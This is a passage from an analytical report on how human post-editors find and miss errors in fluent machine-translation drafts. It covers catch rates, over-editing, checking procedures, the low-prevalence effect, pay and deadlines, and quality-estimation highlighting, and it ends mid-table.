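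The surest way to form an independent interpretation is to translate the sentence before looking at the draft. None of these studies tested this, although several of Green and colleagues' translators moved the draft out of the way and used only parts of it. Translating first is also the most expensive method. At the fees in the earlier cost example, doing so for every sentence would cost at least £100 instead of £60, before counting the time to compare the two versions.

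A company could do this for only part of a text, such as the doses and warnings in a medicine leaflet. Translating a random tenth of the sentences first would add about £10 to the £60 fee. If a third person then checked where the two versions differed in meaning, the company could also estimate m and t, and would know whether its reviewers should trust the machine's interpretation of that kind of text more than their own.

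## Finding errors in text that reads well

A reviewer finds accuracy errors by comparing the draft with the source. When machine translation was clumsy, awkward wording often showed where to look, because a system that got a sentence's meaning wrong usually worded it badly too. Reviewers can't rely on awkward wording to find errors in a fluent draft.

In *A Comparative Quality Evaluation of PBSMT and NMT using Professional Translators*, Castilho, Moorkens and colleagues (2017) compared statistical and neural translation as neural systems were coming into use. They translated 1,000 passages of English course material into German, Greek, Portuguese and Russian with one system of each type, and professional translators scored the output on four-point scales. The neural output scored higher for fluency in all four languages. Scores for how much of the meaning was preserved changed less than the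 fluency scores in every language, and in German they fell from 2.85 to 2.79 while fluency rose from 2.60 to 2.95. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the translators' error counts show a similar pattern, with mixed results for omissions, additions and mistranslations.

### Accuracy errors in good prose

Mihalache and Varela Salinas (2026), in *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation*, had students translate a German news report on Spanish inflation into Spanish with ChatGPT-4.5 and correct the result. The report is only 127 words long, but the draft printed in the paper contains a wrong number and an omission that someone reading only the Spanish could not detect. The German gives the European Central Bank's inflation target as *knapp zwei Prozent*, just under two percent, and the draft has *2 por ciento*. In the German, economists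 had on average (*im Schnitt*) expected inflation of 2.0 percent, but the draft leaves out "on average", so the economists all seem to have agreed.

A lost negation can be just as hard to see. If a lease contains the sentence "The tenant is not liable for frost damage", a German draft might read *Der Mieter haftet für Frostschäden*. The German is fluent, but without *nicht* it makes the tenant liable.

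A wrong word is harder to notice when it fits the subject. In one of the drafts that Picinini and Castilho studied, instructions for buying on eBay as a guest used the word *hóspede*, which means a guest in a hotel. Picinini and Castilho counted this among the errors a reader can find without the source text, since nobody shops on eBay as a hotel guest. An error is less obvious in Google's Japanese translation of a sentence about Apple in 1996, when the company needed a new operating system and its chief executive, Gil Amelio, "turned to NeXT Computer". In the translation, Amelio moved to NeXT, as if to a new job, which is believable because executives do change jobs.

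### One text, two systems

The Amelio sentence comes from *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (Yamada, 2019). Yamada ran the same experiment before and after Google switched to neural translation. The first version, published in 2014, had 43 students of English in Japan correct Google's statistical translation of a 486-word Wikipedia passage about Steve Jobs. In 2017, another 28 students with similar English test scores corrected Google's neural translation of the same passage. They worked at home, had a week for the whole assignment, and saw the source and the draft side by side.

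| | Statistical draft | Neural draft |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the draft | 31 | 10 |
| Corrected, on average | 24.1 | 6.8 |
| Left in the text | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Catch rate | 77.7% | 68% |

The final text from the better draft had less than half as many major errors, but the students corrected a smaller share of the errors they were given. At their catch rate with the statistical system, they would have left 10 × (1 − 0.777), or 2.2 errors, instead of 3.2. A company that had measured its reviewers' catch rate on the statistical system and assumed it still held would have underestimated the remaining errors by nearly a third.

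Students also removed fewer errors from the neural draft than from the statistical one, 6.8 compared with 24.1, for about the same effort. They rated the effort of correcting the neural draft at 79 percent of the effort of translating by hand, and the statistical draft at 75 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. By the earlier cost formula, each error in the neural draft would have to do about three and a half times as much damage to justify the same fee.

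Yamada thinks the catch rate fell because the neural system makes the same kinds of errors as the students. Mistranslations were the largest category of error both in the neural draft and in the students' own translations, where they made up 42 percent of errors. The statistical draft also had many untranslated words, over-literal phrases and syntax errors, which students find easy to correct. A student who misunderstands a source sentence has no reason to change a draft translation that contains the same mistake.

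Two sentences caused the most trouble in both experiments. The first stated that Jobs "was credited" in *Toy Story* as an executive producer, but the neural draft stated that he became a member. The students edited this sentence more than most, so many probably noticed something was wrong, but some changed it to say that he had invested money. They edited the second sentence, about Amelio, less than average, and it accounted for 38 percent of all the errors they left. Comparing the draft more closely with the source might have exposed the error about Amelio, but to fix the one about Jobs, the students needed a dictionary or better English.

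These sentences also suggest a simpler explanation for the lower catch rate, that the newer system had stopped making the easy errors. Suppose the ten errors in the neural draft had all been in the statistical draft, and students had missed them at the same rate there. They would then have caught 82 percent of the other 21. Without those 21 errors, the overall catch rate would fall from 78 to 68 percent even if the students checked just as carefully. People also tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

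The fall is uncertain, because ten percentage points is a single error in a draft with ten major errors, and Yamada found no statistically significant difference between the two rates. The comparison used one text and two separate groups of students, none of them translation majors. The catch rates cover only major errors, while the number of minor errors in the draft rose from 12 to 17. Catch rates also varied far more between students than between systems. In both experiments, the weakest student corrected about 40 percent of the major errors and the best about 90 percent.

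### Translators and subject experts

Schaeffer (2022), in *The impact of translation competence on error recognition of neural MT*, tracked the eye movements and keystrokes of 30 European Union translators and 30 students as they corrected the same neural MT errors, and found that translation competence affected how they recognised and corrected the errors.

In *Using error annotation to evaluate machine translation and human post-editing*, Comparin and Mendes (2017) counted errors at Unbabel, a company that sends machine translations to an online community of translators for correction. The texts were travel descriptions and customer service emails that Google had translated from English into Italian. The first round of editing reduced errors by 85 percent, from 1,104 to 170. The 85 percent figure is only what one company's editors achieved on a first pass, though Yamada calls it a professional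 quality standard.

The editors were best at correcting errors that were easy to see. Errors in sentence structure fell from 50 to one and errors in word order from 106 to four. Overall, fluency errors fell by 90 percent and accuracy errors by 77 percent. Errors in names, which are hard to see because a wrong name looks like any other name, fell only from 19 to 15. More fluency errors than accuracy errors remained after editing (83 against 55) only because the drafts had contained so many more of them.

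The error counts by type are less reliable than the total. One person marked each text and could record only one error for each word or phrase, usually choosing the grammatical one. Some errors were therefore recorded only after an editor had fixed a worse one in the same place. Comparin and Mendes recorded no terminology errors in the drafts and 14 after editing.

Knowing the subject may help as much as knowing how to translate. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared two groups that corrected French machine translations of research abstracts about language technology. Four linguists and translators, some of them students or teachers, corrected 194 of 358 faulty passages, or 54 percent. Sixteen researchers in the field corrected 255 of 353, or 72 percent. The linguists and translators left 131 faulty passages untouched, and the researchers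 left 68.

The comparison favours the researchers, though, because Minder and colleagues encouraged them to correct abstracts of their own papers. An author knows what a sentence should mean without reading either version. The researchers were also more prone to omissions and over-literal translations, and errors of meaning made up a larger share of the errors they left uncorrected.

DeepL's drafts received the highest quality scores of the three systems in the study. After editing, however, the texts that began as Systran drafts scored 89.7 out of 100, compared with 84.5 for those that began as DeepL drafts.

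### Drafts from language models

Mihalache and Varela Salinas recorded 132 instances in which ChatGPT had made an error or a student had changed correct text. ChatGPT's errors were 67 of these (50.8 percent). In 28 (21.2 percent), a student made a correct passage incorrect, and in 37 (28.0 percent), a student replaced one correct version with another.

The students corrected 37 (55 percent) of ChatGPT's 67 errors, left 23 and replaced seven with different errors. They also introduced another 28, so the final texts contained 58 errors, only nine fewer than the drafts.

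The post-editors were good at correcting surface errors. They fixed all 12 of ChatGPT's errors in style and in matters such as number formats, half of its 20 terminology errors, but only five of its 19 errors in tense and meaning. Some of the tense errors involved the choice between two Spanish past tenses that are both grammatical, though only one suits a news report about a particular month.

These students had only intermediate German and 45 minutes for the task. All 132 instances also come from 12 of the 20 students. Mihalache and Varela Salinas describe the other eight as free of errors, which is hard to believe. A corrected ChatGPT error counts as an instance, so each of the eight would have needed a perfect draft to start from, yet the other 12 drafts, from the same prompt, averaged more than five errors each. Nobody interviewed the eight students afterwards.

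Studies of professionals who correct language-model drafts, including those on official documents in Spanish and on Atwood's novel, have mostly measured time and overall quality, not the share of errors caught. The best available substitute is a study by Liu and colleagues, in which post-editors corrected a German draft by GPT-4. The share of passages with no errors rose from 33.5 to 45.7 percent, but the number with major errors fell by only 4.3 percent. When post-editors corrected the weaker system's draft, that number fell by 41.3 percent.

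So these professional post-editors removed many minor errors from the GPT-4 draft but hardly reduced the number of major ones, about half of which were accuracy errors. The figures are net changes, so the post-editors could have corrected more major errors than the figures show and introduced new ones.

The post-editors changed 68 percent of GPT-4's passages but only 35 percent of the passages in a human translation, even though raters had judged the human translation worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that errors stand out in a machine's unfamiliar phrasing, while a human translator's errors look familiar. If they are right, reviewers will lose this advantage as models write more like people. The models of late 2026 are well ahead of GPT-4 and ChatGPT-4.5 and their drafts should contain fewer errors, but these results give no reason to think the remaining errors will be easier to find.

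### Over-editing

ChatGPT's post-editors introduced 28 errors, but not because they were unusually careless. Minder and colleagues also recorded what happened when reviewers changed passages that were already correct.

| Reviewers | Changes to correct passages | Changes that created an error |
|---|---|---|
| Students correcting ChatGPT | 65 | 28 (43%) |
| Linguists and translators | 75 | 26 (35%) |
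| Researchers in the field | 132 | 33 (25%) |

In these studies, at least a quarter of the changes to text that was already right introduced an error. The researchers made the most such changes, perhaps because they were rewriting their own work, but the smallest share of theirs introduced errors. Some of the students' errors were trivial, such as writing *1.9 %* where the draft had *1,9 por ciento*. Others changed the meaning, as when one student turned consumer prices into retail prices.

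A reviewer can over-edit and still miss errors. Someone who checks mainly for style will find something to improve in almost any sentence, and may feel thorough without having compared a single figure with the source. The amount of editing is therefore a poor sign of how carefully a reviewer has checked.

### Checking procedures

Mihalache and Varela Salinas recommend two passes. In the first, the reviewer compares the draft with the source to check terminology, tense and meaning, and in the second, the reviewer corrects punctuation and style. This order keeps the reviewer from polishing a sentence that turns out to be wrong, or from mistaking a smooth sentence for a checked one. Mihalache and Varela Salinas did not test the procedure, however, and the most successful revisers in Ipsen and Dam's experiment had started from the translation.

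Better evidence supports going over a text twice. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, had professional translators mark the errors in machine-translated news, then check their own marks. On the second pass, the translators withdrew about a tenth of their marks and added new ones, equal to 30 percent of the original number in Chinese-to-English and 41 percent in English-to-German. Between a quarter and a third of their final marks were therefore for errors they had missed the first time. Separate groups of translators also agreed with each other more after a second pass, which suggests that most of the additions were real errors. But the translators only marked errors and did not correct them. They also looked for every kind of error both times, so the experiment supports a second pass but doesn't show that meaning and style need separate ones.

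A checklist directs the reviewer to details that are easy to miss when comparing the draft with the source. For the inflation report, the reviewer would find each of the seven percentages in the German and tick off the matching figure in the Spanish. They would also check the words around each figure, since a program that compared only the numbers would accept *2 por ciento* for *knapp zwei Prozent* ("just under two percent"). Checking names and abbreviations would reveal that the draft had kept HVPI, the German abbreviation for the European price index, where Spanish uses IPCA. For negation, the reviewer would look for "not" and "never", and also for words such as "unless", "without" and "fail".

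A reviewer can find omissions by going through the source and looking for each phrase in the translation. Checking each phrase of the translation against the source won't reveal them, because the reviewer never comes to the missing phrase.

Reviewers can quickly check a list of names, numbers and negations. Names seem especially worth checking, since Unbabel's editors left 15 of 19 wrong. But this check would miss most accuracy errors. Of the 55 that those editors left, 37 were poor word choices, like the verb in the Amelio sentence. To find these, the reviewer still has to understand each source sentence.

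Existing instructions sometimes direct attention to the wrong errors. *LangMark* (2025), which describes a collection of post-edited translations, reproduces the guidance its linguists received. The first step in that guidance is to compare the source with the machine's suggestion, but the list of typical neural errors begins with word order, spacing and punctuation, and mismatches of gender, number or case, which a reviewer can mostly see without the source. Zhang and Torres-Hostench (2022), in *Training in machine translation post-editing for foreign language students*, built their course around a more useful set of six error types, including accuracy, official names and omissions.

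Nobody appears to have tested whether a checklist or separate passes for meaning and style help post-editors catch more errors. The nearest evidence on negation comes from *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (2023), in which bilingual readers found more negation errors when software highlighted the phrases that differed in meaning. A company could test a checklist by planting errors in drafts, as *QE4PE* did with critical errors, and giving the checklist to half its reviewers.

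Mihalache and Varela Salinas suggest that students give a brief reason for each change, such as accuracy, terminology, grammar or register, to discourage over-editing. A working reviewer could apply the same rule without writing the reasons down, by changing a passage only if they can name the error in it. This is also untested, but it could prevent many errors. If the students correcting ChatGPT's output had left every correct passage alone and made all their other changes, their texts would have contained 30 errors instead of 58.

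## Keeping attention through long jobs, deadlines and piece rates

A post-editor who checks the first page of a manual carefully may check the fortieth much less well. People often blame lost attention, which can mean several things. Reviewers may look less at the source from the first sentence when they have a draft. They may tire over the day. They may also miss errors because errors are rare, even when they are rested and looking in the right place. A break might relieve tiredness, but it won't make a rested reviewer look at the source more often.

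### Time spent looking at the source

In 2018, Stasimioti and Sosoni used an eye tracker to study 12 Greek professional translators for *Translation vs Post-editing of NMT Output*. Each translated two short English texts by hand and post-edited Google's neural translations of two others. On average, they looked at the source text for 4.41 minutes per text when translating and 1.95 minutes when post-editing.

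The texts for post-editing were slightly longer, averaging 140 words against 123, so time per word gives a fairer comparison.

| Seconds of looking per source word | Translating by hand | Post-editing |
|---|---|---|
| At the source | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| At the translation | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Post-editors spent as much time per word on the translation as they did when translating from scratch. They saved time only by spending less of it on the source text, even though a readability formula rated the texts they post-edited as harder than the ones they translated themselves. Stasimioti and Sosoni cite earlier experiments that found a similar shift.

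Some of that drop is harmless, because a post-editor has less need than someone typing a translation to keep glancing back at the source to see what comes next. People reading English for pleasure spend about a quarter of a second on each word, so 0.8 seconds is enough to read the source properly and return to the difficult parts. Stasimioti and Sosoni did not analyse the quality of the finished texts, so we don't know whether it was enough to find the errors.

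Eye trackers also measure fixations, which are brief pauses of the eyes on one spot. Researchers usually take longer fixations as a sign of greater mental effort. Rojo López, Vicente López and Tangsgaard Hvelplund (2024), in *Measuring cognitive effort in post-editing*, had 18 professionals and 20 students correct a Spanish machine translation of a 191-word newspaper article, half of them working from a neural system's draft and half from a statistical system's. Their analysis found shorter fixations with the neural draft, although the professionals' simple averages were almost identical (307 and 306 milliseconds). A short fixation may mean that a sentence was easy or that the post-editor skimmed it. To tell which, researchers would also have to count the errors that post-editors missed.

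In *Reading to Translate or Translating to Read?* (Zhang, Yao and Li, 2026), 26 Chinese student translators worked between English and Chinese, sometimes from scratch and sometimes from GPT-4o drafts. They looked longer at words in the translation that a language model rated as unlikely given the preceding words, but not significantly longer at words that were unlikely as translations of the source.

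If post-editors read this way, they would spend longer on an odd phrase than on a fluent mistranslation. But the result covers translating and post-editing together, and the link with surprising words was not significant for post-editing alone. Zhang and colleagues also warn against taking such weaker links as evidence that post-editors think less about the text.

Fairly few studies have examined post-editors' eye movements. *Association Between Machine Translation Post-Editing and Post-Editors’ Cognition* (2026) pooled 193 results from 19 studies with 492 participants and reported a correlation of 0.47 between post-editing and mental processing. The calculation discarded the direction of many results, so the correlation can't show whether post-editing takes more or less thought than translating.

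### Tiring over a working day

These experiments were too short to show much about tiredness. The Greek translators averaged less than ten minutes per text. Rojo López and colleagues chose a short article partly to avoid tiring participants, and Zhang and colleagues used texts of about 85 words. When a study measured the same people several times, the 2026 meta-analysis used only the first measurement.

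No published experiments seem to track how the share of errors that post-editors catch changes over hours or days. Translators' own reports of tiredness can't replace such experiments, because a tired translator might slow down and catch as many errors as before, while another might feel fine and miss more.

Psychologists have long studied how well people keep watch, but usually with signals that soon disappear, such as a blip on a screen. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that an X-ray stays in view until the radiologist moves on. A sentence also stays in view, so a tired post-editor can reread it. If the client pays by the hour, tiredness may mainly show up as slower work. A post-editor paid by the word loses money by rereading, and so has more reason to move on.

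Catch rates could even improve during a long job, as the reviewer learns the terminology and the errors the system tends to make. To measure the effect of tiredness, a company could give half its reviewers the chapters of a manual in one order and half in the reverse order. It could then compare how many errors the two groups caught in the same chapter, which one group would review early in the day and the other late.

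### Missing errors because they are rare

Airport screeners search thousands of bags for weapons that are almost never there. *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, a 2005 paper by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, started a large body of research on searches for rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in a simulated baggage search, the share of targets people missed rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

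Other experiments have found similar increases. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes miss rates rising from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent only because targets became rarer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking for hazards.

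People could miss more targets because they have become worse at recognising them, or because they want stronger evidence before reporting one. Researchers separate these explanations with two measures:

- sensitivity, *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- criterion, *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *H* is the share of targets the person finds, and *F* is the share of target-free images in which they report a target. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve.

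Suppose a screener finds 90 percent of weapons and wrongly stops 10 percent of harmless bags. The screener's sensitivity is 2.56 and the criterion is 0. If weapons become rare and the criterion rises to 0.75, the screener finds 70 percent of weapons and stops 2 percent of harmless bags. The screener can still tell weapons from harmless objects as well as before, but now misses 30 percent of weapons instead of 10 percent.

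Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people's criterion rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not change significantly. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean that journals published the most striking results. The analysis also left out more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying results because the necessary data were unavailable.

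By analogy, a post-editor who has just read forty correct sentences may need a stronger reason to stop at the forty-first. Reviewers would then catch a smaller share of errors as drafts improve, even if the remaining errors were no harder to recognise. Suppose they catch 90 percent of errors in a draft with 50 errors per hundred sentences, and 70 percent in a draft with one error per hundred. After review, the first draft would have five errors per hundred sentences and the second would have 0.3 on average. The second is still better, but it had 50 times fewer errors before review and has only about 17 times fewer afterward.

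The rarity of errors probably explains little of the lower catch rate that Yamada found with neural drafts. The neural draft in that study had ten major errors in 486 words, or roughly one every two or three sentences, whereas most of the experiments on rare targets put a target in 2 to 5 percent of images. Rarity would matter more in a 2,000-word medicine leaflet with a single wrong dose, where only about one sentence in a hundred has an error.

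Newer translation systems make fewer errors, and the errors are harder to notice. Either change could reduce the share that reviewers catch. To separate the two effects, researchers could plant the same ten errors in two versions of a text, one otherwise correct and one with forty other mistakes. If reviewers caught fewer of the ten in the cleaner version, the planted errors themselves couldn't explain the difference. No published post-editing experiment seems to have done this.

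Counting unnecessary changes could also help explain why a reviewer is missing more errors. A reviewer who needs stronger evidence before changing anything should miss more errors but also make fewer unnecessary changes. If the errors have only become subtler, there is no reason for the number of unnecessary changes to fall.

### Feedback and wandering minds

The laboratory results may overstate the effect for post-editors, who rarely learn whether their judgments were right. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the shift was larger when people got this feedback after every image. In recent experiments on spotting cancer cells and road hazards, the shift appeared only with feedback.

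As one category becomes rarer, people who sort ambiguous items without feedback can instead begin to include borderline cases they would previously have left out. A post-editor who did this would respond to a cleaner draft by finding fault with acceptable sentences and over-editing more.

Boredom may be another cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a T among L shapes in 1,420 images. The T appeared in 10 percent of images for one group and 50 percent for the other. After a quarter of the images, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering explained the results better than the T's rarity did.

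Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity probably also has some direct effect. Their evidence that rare targets increase mind wandering is mixed. The low-prevalence group reported more mind wandering after images that contained a T, but not clearly more after images without one, which were 90 percent of the images they saw. The experiment also measured mind wandering but didn't manipulate it, so it can't establish cause as firmly as the paper's title suggests.

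The remedy depends on why reviewers miss errors. Breaks or more varied work might help if their minds are wandering, but may do little for someone who is alert and has come to expect correct sentences. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also made people report more targets that weren't there. Post-editors could practise on drafts full of known errors, but they might then make more unnecessary changes. Someone approving an AI agent's requests could similarly miss a harmful one if nearly all of them are harmless.

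*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduced the effect, so they may help too. Paying by the word rewards post-editors for finishing sentences, whether or not they find the errors.

### What a discounted rate pays for

Clients often pay for post-editing by the word, at a discount from the price of translation. The main argument for the discount is that the draft saves time. At TranslateMedia, post-editing took about 40 percent less time on average, so a 40 percent discount would have left the average translator's hourly earnings unchanged. The client may also have paid for the translation system, and would gain little from supplying a draft without a discount. Agencies were already paying less for sentences that a translation memory, a database of past translations, had partly filled in. Paying by the word also lets the client know the cost in advance, unlike paying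 by the hour.

Translators object that the discount for post-editing is fixed while the time saved varies. Suppose a translator charges £100 per thousand words and takes two hours, earning £50 an hour. At a 40 percent discount, post-editing the same thousand words pays £60. To keep earning £50 an hour, the translator has to finish in 72 minutes.

| Time saved by the draft | Minutes needed | Hourly earnings |
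|---|---|---|
| 43% (Autodesk average) | 68 | £53 |
| 30% (Greek professionals, per word) | 84 | £43 |
| 17% (Autodesk translator who gained least) | 100 | £36 |
| None | 120 | £30 |

The percentages come from experiments, but the other figures are invented. Stasimioti and Sosoni report a saving of 19.8 percent per text, which becomes about 30 percent per word after adjusting for the difference in length.

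A translator who saves 30 percent of the time takes 84 minutes, and has to cut another 12 to keep earning £50 an hour. The Greek professionals spent about a quarter of their post-editing time looking at the source, which would be 21 of those 84 minutes. Cutting that by more than half would save the 12 minutes, and a client who reads only the translation might never notice. Discounts therefore give post-editors a clear incentive to check the source less, though no study has shown that they respond this way.

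A flat discount for post-editing is hardest to justify where machine drafts save little time. Jia, Carl and Wang compared post-editing with translation from scratch among 30 postgraduate students working from English into Chinese. Post-editing was significantly faster for specialised texts but not for general ones. At Autodesk, the fastest translators gained least from post-editing, so a flat discount would have reduced their hourly earnings the most.

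Some of the Greek professionals thought post-editing rates were unfair or said the work made their job harder. Most of those with negative views had many years' experience or worked mainly on marketing texts. Others found post-editing useful and wanted to offer it. In Britain, pay was among the main concerns in the 2026 report from the translators' institute.

The more post-editing a translator does, the more the discount lowers their income. If post-editing takes up a quarter of their hours, close to the average share of work in the British survey, a fall from £50 to £43 an hour for that work would lower their total income by 3.5 percent. A translator who did only post-editing would lose 14 percent.

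Paying by the hour removes the reward for rushing, but the client bears the risk that a job takes longer than expected. Some clients have tried paying by how much the post-editor changes. This would reward unnecessary edits and pay little for checking a sentence and correctly leaving it alone.

Rojo López and colleagues question whether time is a fair basis for pay, because they found almost no correlation between how long people took and how long their eye fixations lasted. But they seem to have compared the length of each fixation, tens of thousands in all, with the time for the whole job. Single fixations vary so much that the correlation could be close to zero even if longer jobs took far more effort.

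### Deadlines and expected speeds

A deadline can limit checking time even when the pay is good. A manager who schedules 6,000 words for a seven-hour day allows 70 minutes per thousand words. The Greek professionals took about 57 minutes per thousand to post-edit, but they couldn't use dictionaries or the internet. The professionals in Rojo López and colleagues' study could, and those with the neural draft averaged 27 minutes for 191 words, or 143 minutes per thousand. They spent 29 percent of that time searching the web.

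The second group worked on a newspaper article, a type of text new to them, and their times varied widely. Neither experiment set a deadline. A 70-minute schedule would have left the Greek group with time to spare but given the Spanish group half the time they took. Skipping web searches would not have been enough for the Spanish group to meet that schedule, since the rest of their work took about 100 minutes per thousand words.

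The best-known experiment on time pressure, by Lynne Bowker in 2005, used translation memories instead of machine translation. *Quantifying the Influence of MT Output in the Translators' Performance* (Zampieri and Vela, 2014) describes how Bowker gave one group of translators no memory, a second group an ordinary memory, and a third a memory with planted errors. Bowker concluded that translators under time pressure tended not to be critical enough of the memory's suggestions.

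Bowker called the experiment a pilot study. As Zampieri and Vela describe it, the experiment varied the translation memory but not the deadline, so it can show that hurried translators accepted bad suggestions, but not how many they would have accepted with more time. Translators may also trust a translation memory more than a machine's draft, since its suggestions usually come from earlier human translations.

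A company could measure the effect of its deadlines by giving some reviewers 70 minutes per thousand words and others 100, with the same draft and the same hourly pay. If the extra half hour let reviewers remove one more error per thousand words, it would be worth paying for whenever that error would cost more than £25, which is the cost of half an hour of a reviewer's time in the example above.

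## Marking likely errors for the reviewer

Besides scoring a whole draft, quality estimation software can mark the words most likely to be wrong, usually by colouring them on the post-editor's screen. This is called word-level quality estimation. The marks could draw attention to a mistranslation that reads well, or to one wrong dose in a long, otherwise correct leaflet. They could also make the reviewer less careful with unmarked text.

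### Two ways to find suspect words

One method is to train a model on translations in which people have marked the errors. xCOMET, a widely used model of this kind, compares the draft with the source and estimates how likely each word is to be correct or to contain a minor, major or critical error. By default, it gives each word the most likely label. Suppose it gives a word a 45 percent chance of being correct, 25 percent of a minor error, 20 percent of a major one and 10 percent of a critical one. The word stays unmarked, even though its estimated chance of containing an error is 55 percent. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) instead adds up the three error probabilities and marks every word whose total is above a chosen threshold. A company can lower the threshold to find more errors, but this also produces more false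 alarms.

The other method uses the translation system's uncertainty and needs no human labels. A neural system calculates a probability for every word it writes, and a low probability can be a warning. A better approach is to recalculate the probabilities ten times, each time with random parts of the network switched off, and mark the words whose probability varies most. This requires access to the system's internals, which a company that buys translations from an online service may not have. A system can also give a wrong word a high probability, or a correct word a low one because another word would do equally well. Researchers have tried similar marks on AI-written code.

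Neither method is very accurate. Sarti and colleagues compared the marks on an English-to-Italian test with the words that a post-editor had changed. With xCOMET's default labels, the post-editor had changed 51 to 60 percent of the marked words, but the marks covered only 26 to 32 percent of all the changed words. If the post-editor had changed 100 words, the version that marked fewer words would have marked about 43, 26 of them correctly, and missed the other 74. Sarti and colleagues warn that post-editors who assume such marks are complete may overlook the remaining errors.

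Some of this inaccuracy is unavoidable because editors disagree about what needs changing. On texts that six professionals had each post-edited, the best trained model predicted an editor's changes about as well as the other editors' changes did.

### Testing marks with professionals

*QE4PE* involved 42 professional translators, half working from English into Italian and half into Dutch. In each language, three translators post-edited the texts in advance, 12 did the main task, and six judged the results. All 24 translators in the main task corrected the same texts, about 6,800 words of medical abstracts and social media posts.

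The researchers timed these 24 editors on a short trial, then assigned one fast, one average and one slow editor per language to each of four conditions. The first group saw the draft without marks. The second saw marks from xCOMET, and the third saw marks based on the translation system's uncertainty. The fourth saw marks based on edits the three translators had made in advance, with a minor error marked wherever two had changed the text and a major one wherever all three had. The researchers included the human marks to indicate how much software marking could improve.

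No type of mark consistently made editing faster. Editors who had worked with marks later corrected a few more texts without them. By comparison, about two-thirds had been slower with marks on medical texts, taking up to twice as long, and the same proportion had been faster with marks on social media posts, working up to three times as fast. The researchers think this is because editors check the terminology when a medical term is marked, whereas an awkward phrase in a social media post takes seconds to fix. They also write that marks significantly sped up the Italian editors. However, their statistical model of editing time has positive coefficients for marks in Italian, which seems to mean that marks slowed these editors down.

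Marking likely errors led Italian editors to change more of the text and Dutch editors to change less. Italian editors changed 12 to 16 percent of the text with marks and 5 percent without. Dutch editors changed 9 to 11 percent with marks and 14 percent without.

One editor's habits account for almost all of the difference between the Dutch editors who worked with marks and those who worked without them. This is a simpler explanation than the researchers' suggestion that culture may affect how people respond to marks. That editor, who worked at average speed without marks, changed 19 percent of the medical text and 32 percent of the social media text, nearly twice the average for Dutch editors of that speed. The fast and slow Dutch editors without marks changed about as much as others of their speed. Among the Italian editors, those without marks changed less than their counterparts at every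 speed.

### Finding errors or prompting edits

If editors often change marked words, the marks may be on real errors, or the editors may have felt obliged to change whatever was marked. To separate the two, the researchers compared each set of marks with the changes made by editors who had never seen any marks, which showed which marked words people would have changed anyway.

For xCOMET's marks in Italian, which covered 12 percent of the text, the comparison looks like this:

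| Share of text changed | Where xCOMET had marked it | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| By editors who saw the marks | 28% | 14% |
| By editors who didn't | 14% | 4% |

Editors who never saw the marks were 3.5 times as likely to change marked text as unmarked text. For marks placed at random, the ratio was 1.2. So xCOMET was marking passages that professionals wanted to change.

Editors who saw the marks changed twice as much of the marked text as editors who did not, an increase of 14 percentage points. They also changed 10 points more of the unmarked text, so the positions of the marks don't explain all of the increase. Either the marks made editors more suspicious of the whole draft, or these three people edit more than the other three.

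In Dutch, the editors who saw xCOMET's marks changed 24 percent of the marked text and 7 percent of the rest. Those who didn't see the marks changed 28 percent of the marked text and 12 percent of the rest.

### Which planted errors the editors caught

More editing helps only if it removes errors. The researchers had planted 13 serious errors in the drafts, the same ones in both languages. They altered numbers, names and acronyms, and in one medical abstract they removed a negation, so a study that had found no significant differences appeared to have found some. Each condition had six editors, and therefore 78 chances to correct a planted error.

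| Marks shown | Planted errors marked | Corrected, out of 78 | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34 | 44% |
| From other translators' edits | 65% | 49 | 63% |
| From the system's uncertainty | 100% | 47 | 60% |
| From xCOMET | 62% | 47 | 60% |

The researchers report that editors with marks corrected 16 to 20 percentage points more of these errors, a relative increase of about 40 percent.

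Most of the gain came from five errors: four corrupted acronyms and one pair of swapped numbers. Editors without marks corrected these only twice in 30 chances, while editors with marks corrected them 11 to 14 times. On the other eight errors, the catch rate rose only from 67 percent to between 73 and 75 percent. Marks seem most useful for details that readers tend to overlook but can easily check against the source.

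Editors don't always correct the errors that are marked for them. The uncertainty marks covered every planted error, but editors still left 31 of the 78 in place. Both kinds of software marked the missing negation in both languages. Three of the six editors without marks restored it, compared with three of the six who had xCOMET's marks and only two who had the uncertainty marks.

Only three of the 18 editors who worked with the marks agreed that the marks had helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Some called the marks distracting or too inaccurate to rely on, and those who had the human marks were hardly more positive. Editors can't know what they would have missed, so these answers don't refute the higher catch rate. But each condition had only six editors, too few to be confident of the size of the increase.

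The ordinary errors in the drafts give a less favourable picture. Professional judges marked the errors in a random sample of 148 passages before and after editing. These are the average numbers of major errors:

| | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Draft before editing | 55 | 39 |
| Edited without marks | 19 | 24 |
| Edited with marks from other translators | 6 | 32 |
| Edited with uncertainty marks | 42 | 18 |
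| Edited with xCOMET's marks | 28 | 30 |

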